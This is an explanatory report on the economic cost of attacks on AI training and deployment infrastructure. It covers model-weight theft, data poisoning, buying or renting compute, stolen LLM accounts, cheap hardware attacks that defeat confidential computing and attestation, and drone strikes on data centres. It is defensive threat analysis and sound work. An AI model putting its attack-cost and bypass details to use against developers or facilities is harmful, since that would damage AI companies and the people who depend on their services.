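# The economic cost of attacks on AI training and deployment infrastructure

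## What the cost of an attack includes

Training infrastructure is the chips, data centres, software and data that a developer uses to produce a frontier AI model, one of the most capable models of its day. Deployment infrastructure is the systems that store the finished model, run it and deliver its outputs to users. The cost of an attack on either is everything the attacker must spend, or expect to lose, to succeed. Economists and security researchers estimate this cost to get some idea of who could afford an attack, who would find one worthwhile, and how much a defender would have to spend to change that.

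### Targets and aims

An attacker can target computing capacity, training data, or the systems that deliver a model to its users, and may aim to control, corrupt or disable the target. An attacker who controls a cluster of chips can run their own programs on it. One who corrupts a training dataset leaves the developer with a model that misbehaves, perhaps for months before anyone notices. One who disables a data centre stops the work done there. The same target can be attacked for different aims, and the cost of mounting an attack depends on both the target and the aim. Cutting off a building's power, for example, takes different skills and a different amount of money from quietly altering what its computers produce.

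Someone who steals a model copies its weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, and the original keeps working. The thief gains mostly by avoiding the expense of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, put that expense at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen copy costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The study covers only theft. It sets aside tampering and interruption of service, and its list of 38 attack methods leaves out the poisoning of training data. Its reasoning about what a successful attack is worth is harder to apply to these other aims, but its evidence on how intruders get into an AI company is still relevant, because someone who can reach a file to copy it may also be able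 to alter or delete it.

### When an attack pays

Whether an attack is worth attempting depends on more than its price. In its simplest form, the condition is

$$P \cdot V > C + q \cdot F$$

Here *P* is the chance that the attack succeeds, and *V* is the value of success to the attacker, in money or otherwise. *C* is the direct cost, such as equipment, rent, wages and bribes. *q* is the chance that the attacker gets caught, and *F* is what the attacker then loses through fines, prison, confiscation or ruined business.

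An attack with a 30 per cent chance of bringing in $10 million has an expected gain of $3 million. Suppose the attempt costs $1 million and carries a 20 per cent chance of capture. If capture would cost the attacker $5 million, the expected cost is $1 million plus a fifth of $5 million, or $2 million, and the attack pays. If capture would cost $15 million, the expected cost rises to $4 million and the attack no longer pays, even though the target's defences and the price of the attacker's tools are unchanged.

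These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the cost of a real attack, but they show how the terms trade off. The break-even value of *F* is $10 million. With *F* at $5 million, a defender could also reach break-even by cutting the chance of success from 30 to 20 per cent, doubling the direct cost to $2 million, or doubling the chance of capture to 40 per cent. The cheapest option will vary by target.

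Where nobody is likely to catch or punish the attacker, the last term drops out and the defender has to rely on blocking attacks. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses this shorter condition in a game-theoretic model of attackers and defenders. An attack is unprofitable when the chance of blocking it exceeds 1 − *C*/*V*. If the direct cost (*C*) is $1 million and the prize (*V*) is $10 million, the defender would have to block more than nine attempts in ten.

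The condition is crude in several ways. It assumes attackers are indifferent to risk, so a certain loss of $1 million counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million. It includes only one penalty and one chance of capture, whereas *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) gives successful and failed attacks different penalties, and secured and unsecured systems different chances of detection. It also compares attacking with doing nothing, although most attackers could use their time for something else.

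That last omission can matter a good deal. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) models criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment. It estimates that halving the chance that a victim pays, to 28 per cent, would reduce the expected return on an attack to what the criminal could earn as a software engineer in Europe. Eliminating the profit would require cutting that chance to between 2.5 and 4.6 per cent. A defender may therefore deter attackers who have legal alternatives well before the attack becomes unprofitable, but will not deter those without them that early.

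### Why the threat of punishment is cheap

The *q*·*F* term comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offenders as people who commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. The deterrent is then the expected punishment. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) calculated that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100.

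Catching offenders is expensive. According to figures Becker cited, public spending on seven major felonies in the United States in 1965 was about $500 per reported offence and about $2,000 per arrest. Raising a penalty costs much less, particularly if it is a fine, which only transfers money. A state can therefore save on police by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more heavily. In the example above, a 2 per cent chance of losing $150 million deters a risk-neutral attacker as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing $15 million. If the threat works, few people commit the offence, so the state rarely has to punish anyone.

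Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, a paper whose equations concern blockchain security, describes the protection that courts and police provide as an economy of scale. Society pays a fixed cost for them, and they protect an enormous number of transactions that never come before a judge. A bank robber has to overcome the guards, but also faces police reinforcements and then prison. Each branch needs its own guards, while the same police and courts protect every branch at once. Without the police and courts, a bank would need enough guards to outmatch any robber at any moment.

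A state can trade *q* against *F* only so far. Becker noted evidence that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his framework this means that they like risk, and a remote chance of a huge penalty deters such people less than the product of *q* and *F* suggests. Stigler argued that heavy penalties for small offences remove the reason to stop at small ones, since a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. *F* also has a ceiling, because nobody can lose more than their life and assets.

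The largest practical problem in deterring computer crime is probably that *q*, the chance of detection, can be tiny. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) gives a case where experts put the chance of detecting an attacker at 0.2 per cent for each attempt to knock a service offline by flooding it with traffic. Detection would cost that attacker an estimated €2.43 million in legal bills, penalties, damaged reputation and suspended business. The expected punishment is therefore €4,860 per attempt, which is unlikely to deter anyone with a serious reason to attack.

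The risk of conviction grows with repeated offences. Stigler gave the chance of at least one conviction over *n* offences as 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the chance of conviction for each offence, so a hundred attempts at 0.2 per cent each carry an 18 per cent risk. He concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to attempt crimes very rarely and for very large sums. An attack on a frontier AI developer could easily fit that pattern, so the developer should not count on the attacker having a record of earlier, smaller offences.

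### Flow costs and stock costs

The cost of an attack can include flow costs and stock costs. A flow cost is spending that lasts only as long as the activity does, such as the rent and electricity an attacker pays to use chips for a week. A stock cost is the loss of an asset's entire value. An attacker who buys chips and then loses them, for example because the police seize them, loses the full purchase price, however short the attack was.

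In the condition for a profitable attack, a flow cost belongs in *C*, while a stock cost can belong in *C* or *F*. For example, the loss of the attacker's own equipment value belongs in *C* if the attack is certain to make the equipment worthless, but in *F* if that happens only when somebody identifies the attacker. A loss in *F* counts only in proportion to *q*. Analysts who count it in full can make a system look much safer than it is, because the attacker has a good chance of avoiding the loss.

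Stock costs make attractive deterrents because they are cheap for people who don't cheat. Budish gives two everyday examples: customers trust a brand far more than the firm's last 24 hours of advertising would justify, and a country's security depends on more than its current spending on soldiers at the border. Collateral is the easiest example to quantify. Budish reports estimates that general-purpose collateral costs its owner less than 1 per cent of its value a year. On that basis, a firm can post $10 million for under $100,000 a year, and it loses the $10 million if it cheats and a court enforces the claim. Without somebody able to seize the collateral, a cheat pays only the flow cost.

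### The next attack and the first one

The full cost of an attack can be quite different from its marginal cost. The full cost includes hiring the team, finding the flaw, and writing and testing the tools. The marginal cost is the cost of one more attack once all of that is in place. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) includes both in its formula for a criminal's profit, as a handling cost for each ransom and a fixed cost for operating the malicious software. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) similarly multiplies the profit per exploit (a working method of abusing a software flaw) by the number of victims, then subtracts the one-off cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit.

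Spreading a one-off cost over many attacks makes each one cheaper. As an example of a common style of estimate, RAND gives a price of $500,000 to buy or develop a means of running code remotely through the Chrome browser. If an attacker uses it against fifty organisations, the cost falls to $10,000 each, provided that nobody discovers and repairs the flaw in the meantime. RAND warns that states routinely maintain such capabilities and use them many times, so their marginal cost is far below the full, end-to-end cost. An estimate of the full cost is therefore of some use to a developer in assessing newcomers, but may be badly misleading about an intelligence service that made the investment years ago.

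There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an attacker can spread the cost of tools that work only on AI companies over few targets. The cost of attacking widely used components can be spread over many more. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* observes that an exploit for an application with 10,000 users is likely to be cheaper than one for an application with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper, which draws attackers towards popular software. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, studied the same problem in packaged systems, where a thief can exploit one vulnerability at many installations. An AI developer that runs the same software as thousands of other firms shares their exposure, and an attacker may have already recovered the cost of the tools from attacks on those firms.

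### The attacker's cost and the victim's loss

News reports usually measure the cost of an attack by the victim's loss. That figure doesn't directly measure what the attacker spent, and is often a poor guide to what the attacker gained. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* treats all three as separate variables, and Becker likewise distinguished the harm an offence causes from the offender's gain. The loss and the gain are equal when cash is stolen, but Stigler noted that criminals value most other stolen goods at less than their victims do.

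Disabling a data centre is an extreme case. Suppose an outage costs a developer $50 million. An attacker with no interest in harming the developer gains nothing from it, so the attack is not worthwhile however little it costs. A competitor, an extortionist or a hostile government might value the same outage highly, conceivably at more than $50 million. The victim's loss helps in deciding how much to spend on protection, but it cannot be used as an estimate of *C* or *V*.

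### What published figures leave out

The available numbers are of four kinds, which measure different things. A measured cost is what somebody spent, and a market price is what a seller charges. An expert's estimate is a judgement, and an illustration is a made-up figure that shows how a calculation works.

Measured costs come mostly from researchers, who tend to count computing but leave out wages and failed attempts. Anthropic has published several for its Claude Mythos Preview model, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". *What Claude Mythos Actually Costs to Run*, a summary by the security vendor Liverton Security, relays a figure of about $50 for finding one vulnerability during a scanning exercise that cost $20,000. Both figures can be correct, but nobody knew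 beforehand which part of the search would succeed, so an attacker would have had to budget much closer to $20,000 than to $50.

According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model could turn a known flaw into a working attack for less than $2,000 in tokens. It produced exploits for 18 of 21 published Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes. This is strong evidence that one stage of an attack has become cheap. The $2,000 covers the use of the model, but not the people who set up the work and checked the results, or the cost of breaking into a real organisation that still has the flaw, staying there unnoticed and doing something useful to the attacker.

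The market price of an attack tool doesn't include the cost of getting access to the target. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. That price is accurate but barely matters to an outsider, because the expensive part is getting somebody to plug the cable into the right machine inside a guarded building.

Expert estimates can cover costs that prices miss, but few people can test them. RAND interviewed 32 experts and scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method would be for each of five classes of attacker. The scores roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions, and the experts agreed much less about the most capable attackers than about the weaker ones. For most methods, the scores also assume a target with the ordinary security of an average technology company, so they do not apply directly to a developer that has spent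 heavily on protection. The scores are hard to check against real attacks, since many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

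## Buying, renting or hijacking computing capacity

Companies buy and rent computing capacity every day, so its prices are better published than those of most things an attacker might want. The ways to get it range from buying an AI company for more than a trillion dollars to defeating a single server's protections with $50 of parts. They also give the attacker different capabilities. For example, someone who rents as many chips as a leading laboratory has can train or run a model, but gets no control over the laboratory's own model.

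### Buying a company

In November 2026, investors put $11 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. The valuation had been $852 billion in March, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that the company had first sought $1.4 trillion. Investors paid this price for less than 1 per cent of the company, and the $1.25 trillion figure assumes that all the other owners would sell at the same price. A buyer who wanted the whole company would also have to persuade the owners who value it most to sell.

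Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) valued it at $2.01 trillion at the start of trading. Two weeks later, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* valued it at about $1.63 trillion, even though the shares had reached $122.18, higher than at any time on their first day. The two reports presumably used different share counts. The price had fallen as low as $73.85 in between, so the same stake cost about two-thirds more at the high than at the low.

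Even paying Anthropic's full market value would not buy control of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while all the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9 per cent. A buyer of every ordinary share would therefore own nearly all of the company's financial value but still lose any such vote that the founders opposed. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

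An attacker who wanted control would have to get it from the founders or the trustees. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the special share. Each also held between 241 million and 246 million ordinary shares at the end of September, counting certain stock options. At $122.18 a share, each founder's holding is worth roughly $30 billion. The founders would be expensive to bribe because they would lose so much if the company failed.

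Smaller companies cost far less to buy. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) gives the price as $12,930,300,000, about 1 per cent of OpenAI's valuation. A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down Nvidia's offer of $500 million for a minority stake, which would have valued the company at $7 billion. Nvidia agreed to pay 85 per cent more than that valuation for control, though some of the increase must reflect the general rise in AI valuations over the year.

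Nvidia doesn't yet control Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relays a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) expects scrutiny in Europe too. A foreign buyer of an American AI company would also face a national security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and the president can block such a purchase. Small foreign stakes attract less resistance, and backers from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's November round. The worst part of a review for an attacker is probably that officials ask who the buyer is and what they want before the buyer controls anything.

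A buyer can sometimes get most of what it wants from a company without acquiring it. Nvidia, for example, licensed the technology of Groq, another chip company, and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal. According to Stan's article, the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review, so an attacker could not rely on such a deal to escape attention.

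A buyer can also lose part of what it paid for. After SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, OpenAI announced it would withdraw its models from Cursor. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI could not be sure SpaceX would keep to its contract. Suppliers, customers and staff could all leave a company if they distrusted its new owner.

The purchase price overstates the cost for an attacker who can resell the company intact, but an attacker who intends to damage it will lose most of that money. Buying a frontier developer may therefore make sense for a rival or an investor seeking influence, but it is a very expensive form of sabotage.

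### Building a cluster

An attacker who only needs the chips can buy those instead. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese report from November 2026, cites the *Financial Times* as putting the international price of a system built on Nvidia's B300 chip at about $600,000. The report doesn't give the number of chips in each system, but AI servers commonly hold eight, which would make the price $75,000 per chip. On that assumption, 100,000 chips would take 12,500 systems and cost $7.5 billion, excluding the building, cooling and the network connecting the systems.

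A cluster of that size is large but no longer exceptional. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors on an estimated 751 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 processors would draw about 160 megawatts. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and older data centres would have to be rebuilt to run them. The attacker would therefore need a specialised site with a power connection that is very hard to hide.

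Electricity adds relatively little to the bill. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, 160 megawatts for 90 days would cost about $28 million.

The owner still has the chips at the end. Accountants often spread the price of such equipment evenly over six years, so $7.5 billion of hardware would lose about $310 million of its value in 90 days. But some chips have recently risen in price. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that one Nvidia workstation chip, listed at about $8,565 in March 2025, now costs $16,000. In such a market, an attacker who could resell the cluster might recover nearly all of the purchase price, or even make a profit. If the police seized the cluster, the attacker would lose the full $7.5 billion.

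Some buyers can borrow part of the money. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against its installed chips and its customers' contracted payments. An attacker without paying customers would have only the chips to offer as collateral, and would have to explain to the lender what they were for.

### Renting a cluster

Renting replaces the purchase price with a flow cost. The sum is

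$$\text{rent} = \text{chips} \times \text{price per chip-hour} \times 24 \times \text{days}$$

At an illustrative $2 an hour, 100,000 chips for 90 days cost $432 million. That hourly rate is now out of date for most chips. *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), a Russian report on data from the research firm Silicon Data, shows the hourly rent of an H100, a previous-generation Nvidia chip, rising from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August. The newer B200 cost between $5.50 and $5.80. Nebius charges considerably more for capacity rented without a long commitment, according to the price list in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

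| Chip and price | Price per chip-hour | 100,000 chips for 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Illustration | $2.00 | $432 million |
| H100, Silicon Data, August 2026 | about $3.00 | about $650 million |
| H100, Nebius, from October 2026 | $4.50 | $972 million |
| B200, Silicon Data, August 2026 | $5.50–5.80 | $1.19–1.25 billion |
| B200, Nebius, from October 2026 | $8.50 | $1.84 billion |
| B300, Nebius, from October 2026 | $9.50 | $2.05 billion |

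The rates are market prices, and the totals assume that the attacker could rent 100,000 chips at the same rate per chip as a few. For the B300, the total is about 27 per cent of the estimated $7.5 billion purchase cost. Renting for eleven months at the same rate would cost as much as buying the servers.

Prices in China give a different ratio of rent to purchase price. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine and a top rent of 85,000 yuan a month for the same model in the Yangtze River Delta. At that rent, 40 months would cost as much as buying the machine, and 90 days would cost about 7 per cent of the purchase price. If each machine holds eight chips, the rent is around $2.20 per chip-hour, close to the illustrative $2. SMM warns that a single sale quote is not enough to establish the general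 market price, so the 40-month figure could be quite inaccurate.

Rental price indexes differ widely. Silicon Data's figures imply that B200 rents rose by roughly 15 per cent between January and August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from another data firm, Ornn, that put the rise since January at 120 per cent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $5.45 an hour in November for the newest group of chips, but that group mixes data-centre chips with a gaming card. Renting 100,000 current Nvidia chips for 90 days would probably cost $1 billion to $2 billion. An estimate based on the old rate of $2 an hour would be too low by more than half.

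Renting for a short attack requires much less money up front than buying, and the attacker has no hardware for the police to confiscate. But renting can cost more overall. A buyer who loses only $310 million in wear, plus the cost of power and a site, may spend less than a renter who pays $2.05 billion. The extra money lets the renter start sooner and walk away afterward.

### Limits on supply

Those sums apply only if someone has 100,000 chips to spare, and in late 2026 hardly anyone did. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the computing resources the company had supplied to cloud companies were running at full capacity, IT之家 reports. Customers renewing multi-year contracts for Nvidia's previous generation of chips were paying up to twice the original price. The shortage had been building since at least the spring, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great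 GPU Shortage* described a rush for rental capacity and a 40 per cent rise in H100 rents.

The market for immediate rental is also thin. SMM's report describes a buyer in South China who wanted at most ten H200 machines, and that order was large enough for SMM to treat the buyer's budget as a possible reference price. An attacker would need more than a thousand times as many. An order of that size would push up the price, and the provider might have to remove existing customers to fill it.

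A provider with full order books has little reason to accept a customer for 90 days when others will sign for a year or more. A one-year commitment at the Nebius rate for B300s would cost the attacker $8.3 billion, more than the estimated price of the servers. Providers would probably discount a one-year contract, but a minimum term could still remove most of the advantage of renting.

The shortage makes it hard to buy hardware directly. The research firm TrendForce expects memory chips, which AI servers also need, to remain scarce through 2027. The New Indian Express notes that large technology companies secure supplies through long-term agreements, while smaller buyers have less bargaining power. A newcomer with enough money might still have to wait behind established customers.

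Suppliers increasingly care who their customers are. Nvidia has told data-centre and cloud partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to customers outside China, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by IT之家. Sales staff reportedly passed on the requirement verbally, and it applies only to future contracts. A limit on the overall customer mix wouldn't stop any particular tenant, but a customer seeking a billion-dollar contract can expect questions about its owners and its source of funds, and the provider can cut it off later. Front companies could split the order into smaller ones, but that would scatter the chips across sites, making them harder to use for one large training run.

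### Stolen accounts

Attackers can run large language models (LLMs) at someone else's expense by obtaining a victim's cloud credentials. The provider then bills the victim. Security researchers call this theft of access "LLMjacking". According to MSSP Alert, attackers have used it to reach models on services including OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic and Google's Vertex AI.

The most widely quoted loss is a calculation in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, by the cloud security company Sysdig, which estimated that misuse of an account with access to Claude 2 could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. Newer models such as Claude 3 Opus might cost two or three times as much. MSSP Alert gave a maximum of $100,000 a day, but also reported an actual case in which the victim owed $30,000 after three hours. At that rate the bill would have reached $240,000 in a day, so the published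 maximum may be too low for a large account.

These figures date from 2024, and the models and prices are out of date. They also measure victims' losses rather than thieves' income. Anyone reselling stolen access has to charge less than the provider, or customers would have no reason to take the risk. Sysdig analysed one set of prompts from hijacked accounts and found that about 95 per cent were role-play. Many of the users apparently wanted entertainment, and it seems unlikely that they would have paid anything close to $46,000 a day for it.

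Even the worst of these cases is small compared with a frontier cluster. Renting 100,000 H100s at the Nebius rate costs $10.8 million a day. A thief would need 108 simultaneous victims, each losing $100,000 a day, to match that. Bills for model access also include the provider's margin, so they would represent less computing than the same amount spent on chips.

Stolen model access is also unsuitable for many purposes because it only lets the thief send prompts to a finished model. Training a new one requires direct control of the chips. A stolen cloud account might provide that control, but providers commonly cap how many accelerators an account can start without approval. Large-scale theft is also conspicuous, because a sudden jump in consumption is one of the main signs of a hijacked account. LLMjacking can therefore supply a modest amount of computing cheaply for a short time, but it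 is almost certainly a poor way to assemble enough for a frontier training run.

### Machines within reach

An attacker may want the data or model on a particular machine more than its computing power. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to protect data and models from whoever owns the machine. An AI developer might use it to run a model in a rented data centre without letting the staff there copy the weights.

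The protection has two parts. The processor encrypts what it keeps in memory, so that the owner sees only scrambled data even with full control of the operating system. It also produces an attestation, a statement about what software it is running, signed with a secret key inside the chip. The customer checks the signature before sending anything valuable. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell versions, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes their use in cloud services, AI, finance and defence contracting.

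Two teams showed in 2025 that cheap equipment could defeat these protections. The device used in the Battering RAM attack, by De Meulemeester, Oswald, Verbauwhede and Van Bulck, cost $50 (The Hacker News, 2025). It sits between the processor and its memory, passes the checks at start-up, and can later corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. It works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, but only on machines with DDR4 memory, an older generation.

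TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published that October, extended this type of physical attack to the newer DDR5 memory. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers extracted the secret keys that sign attestations from fully updated machines. They could then run work on Nvidia chips outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation check. This is more serious than reading one machine's memory, because a customer who checked the signature would have no warning that the protection was missing.

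The $50 and $1,000 figures are measured costs of parts and exclude the researchers' time and skill. Both teams published their designs, which makes a second attack much cheaper than the first. The attacker also needs physical access to the machine and, for TEE.fail, must already control its operating system, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out. For an outsider, as with the $180 USB cable, the expensive part is reaching the machine. The machine's owner, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, already has both kinds of access.

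The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel likewise keeps its existing position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). In response to Battering RAM, however, Intel said that a memory encryption feature on some Xeon processors can offer additional protection, and it urged customers to secure their machines physically. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

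The manufacturers' position is consistent with their technical documents, but it means that a customer in a rented data centre must still trust the people who run it, which the technology was meant to make unnecessary. This matters little to a developer that owns its building and vets its staff, but one that rents machines from a stranger should probably trust an attestation no more than it trusts the stranger's physical security.

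## Disabling data centres

An attacker who only wants to stop a machine from working can break something it depends on, and doesn't need to touch the machine, log in to it or stay hidden afterwards. The attack can cost a tiny fraction of what the site is worth.

### Why the sites are vulnerable

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* lists three weaknesses of data centres: size, fixed location and systems that depend on one another. Data centres have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and those that train frontier models can be much larger. Stargate UAE, an AI campus planned in the United Arab Emirates, was originally to cover ten square miles. Most sites are above ground and hard to conceal, and they can't move when a threat appears, so an attacker can spend months planning.

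The chips also need constant power and cooling. Mint points out that damage to either can shut down a facility even if its servers are intact. Firefighting can also shut one down. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that a strike on one Amazon site started a fire, and emergency crews then cut both the mains and the generator power.

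How long the site stays closed depends largely on spare parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) found that many critical components were on back-order for several years. An operator without a spare may have to wait in the same queue as everyone building a new data centre.

### The Gladstone estimate

Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote that study for Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security. It includes an estimate that an attacker could put a $2 billion data centre out of use for more than six months by spending $20,000 to $30,000.

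The estimate came from a November 2024 tour of a data centre that housed AI clusters for one of the largest cloud companies. Former special forces operators and intelligence professionals joined the tour. One operator thought a strike capable of destroying a key component would cost under $20,000, provided the attacker already had the necessary parts. When asked how long it would then take to get the facility running again, the site's head of security replied, "A year? Six months at least."

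Both halves of the estimate are expert judgements, and nobody has tested them together. The study is also heavily redacted. The authors removed the component and the technique at their sources' request, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking what the price includes. They don't explain how "under $20,000" became $20,000 to $30,000, and the operator's proviso suggests that some of the equipment may cost extra. The head of security knew the building well, but six months was still a guess. The authors acknowledge that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for parts.

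They also say the weakness is easy to fix. One operator told them that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the lowest-cost variants of the attack. The estimate therefore applies to sites without those additions, and could already be out of date for owners who have installed them. It is best read as evidence that some very expensive sites had not taken this inexpensive precaution.

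### The strikes of 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers and What That Does* describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, according to Desmarais (2026).

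The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an early assessment by the American think tank CSIS, called the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, affecting everything from banking to consumer services.

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of its three UAE zones (a zone is a cluster of one or more data centres). The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the Bahrain region stayed available after losing one zone in March, but became unavailable after disruption to a second in April. Amazon said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027, which suggests the outage there will last at least eight months.

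That is consistent with the Gladstone study's guess of six months to a year, but only weakly supports it, because repairs during a war, at a site the enemy may hit again, are bound to be slower than repairs after a single act of sabotage. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again in July, this time with missiles, and WTOP News' *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026) reports that satellite images showed extensive damage.

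On 11 March, a strike on a data centre linked to Iran's Bank Sepah disrupted salary payments to parts of the Iranian military and disabled online banking, at least temporarily. In September, Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres cut off 100,000 households, according to *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026).

Ukraine responded in early October with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), an Armenian report from 15 October, said two of the three sites were still offline. It quoted Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, as saying that nobody really knew how bad the damage was. Ukrainian drones also hit a data centre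 belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior manager said operations were unaffected, but the site was still under construction, so the strike is little evidence of how well a working data centre would have coped.

In a report carried by Egypt Independent, CNN counted at least five data centres attacked in the Gulf by August. NBC has counted at least 27 attacks. To calculate a success rate, an analyst would also need to know how many attempts missed or were stopped by air defences.

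Published accounts of these strikes describe the damage in some detail but rarely give the cost of the weapons. The Vietnamese report *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI*, from Thanh Niên, gives a general figure of a few tens of thousands of dollars for a drone that can badly damage a data centre worth billions. This is close to the Gladstone estimate, but it covers only one drone, and an attack may need several. The missiles Iran used in July presumably cost much more.

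### The ratio of damage to cost

An attacker who spends $30,000 to cause $2 billion of damage does about $67,000 of damage per dollar. At $20,000, the ratio is 100,000 to one. Such comparisons, common in discussions of drone warfare, show that a weapon's price won't deter anyone, but they greatly overstate how cheap the attack is.

An attack that closes a $2 billion data centre for six months doesn't destroy its full value. If the owner spreads the cost evenly over six years, six months of lost use is worth about $167 million. Repairs and lost business would add to that, perhaps by a lot, but most of the chips may still work when the power comes back.

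The attacker's side of the calculation leaves out even more. The attacker has to choose the target, work out which part matters and get the weapon within range. Air defences stop some attempts, and others miss. A victim that survives may retaliate. The table adds these items one at a time. Only the $2 billion and the $30,000 come from the Gladstone study, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| What the sum includes | Attacker's cost | Damage | Damage per dollar spent |
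|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full value of the site, one successful attempt | $30,000 | $2 billion | $67,000 |
| Six months' lost use instead of full value | $30,000 | $167 million | $5,600 |
| Nine failures for each success | $300,000 | $167 million | $560 |
| $3 million for planning and targeting | $3.3 million | $167 million | $50 |
| A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion to retaliation | $103.3 million | $167 million | $1.60 |

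With these inputs, the ratio falls from 67,000 to less than two, and retaliation accounts for nearly all of the final cost. The damage column also shows the victim's loss rather than the attacker's gain.

Including retaliation is realistic. The United States attacked an Iranian data centre after Iran's strikes, and Ukraine hit Yandex after Russia had bombed Ukrainian sites. But a country already at war may have little more to lose, because its enemy is bombing it anyway. For that country the last row hardly applies, and the ratio returns to around 50. This may be why the attacks of 2026 came from countries at war. In peacetime, the threat of retaliation matters much more, and it is the basis of mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal for deterrence between states.

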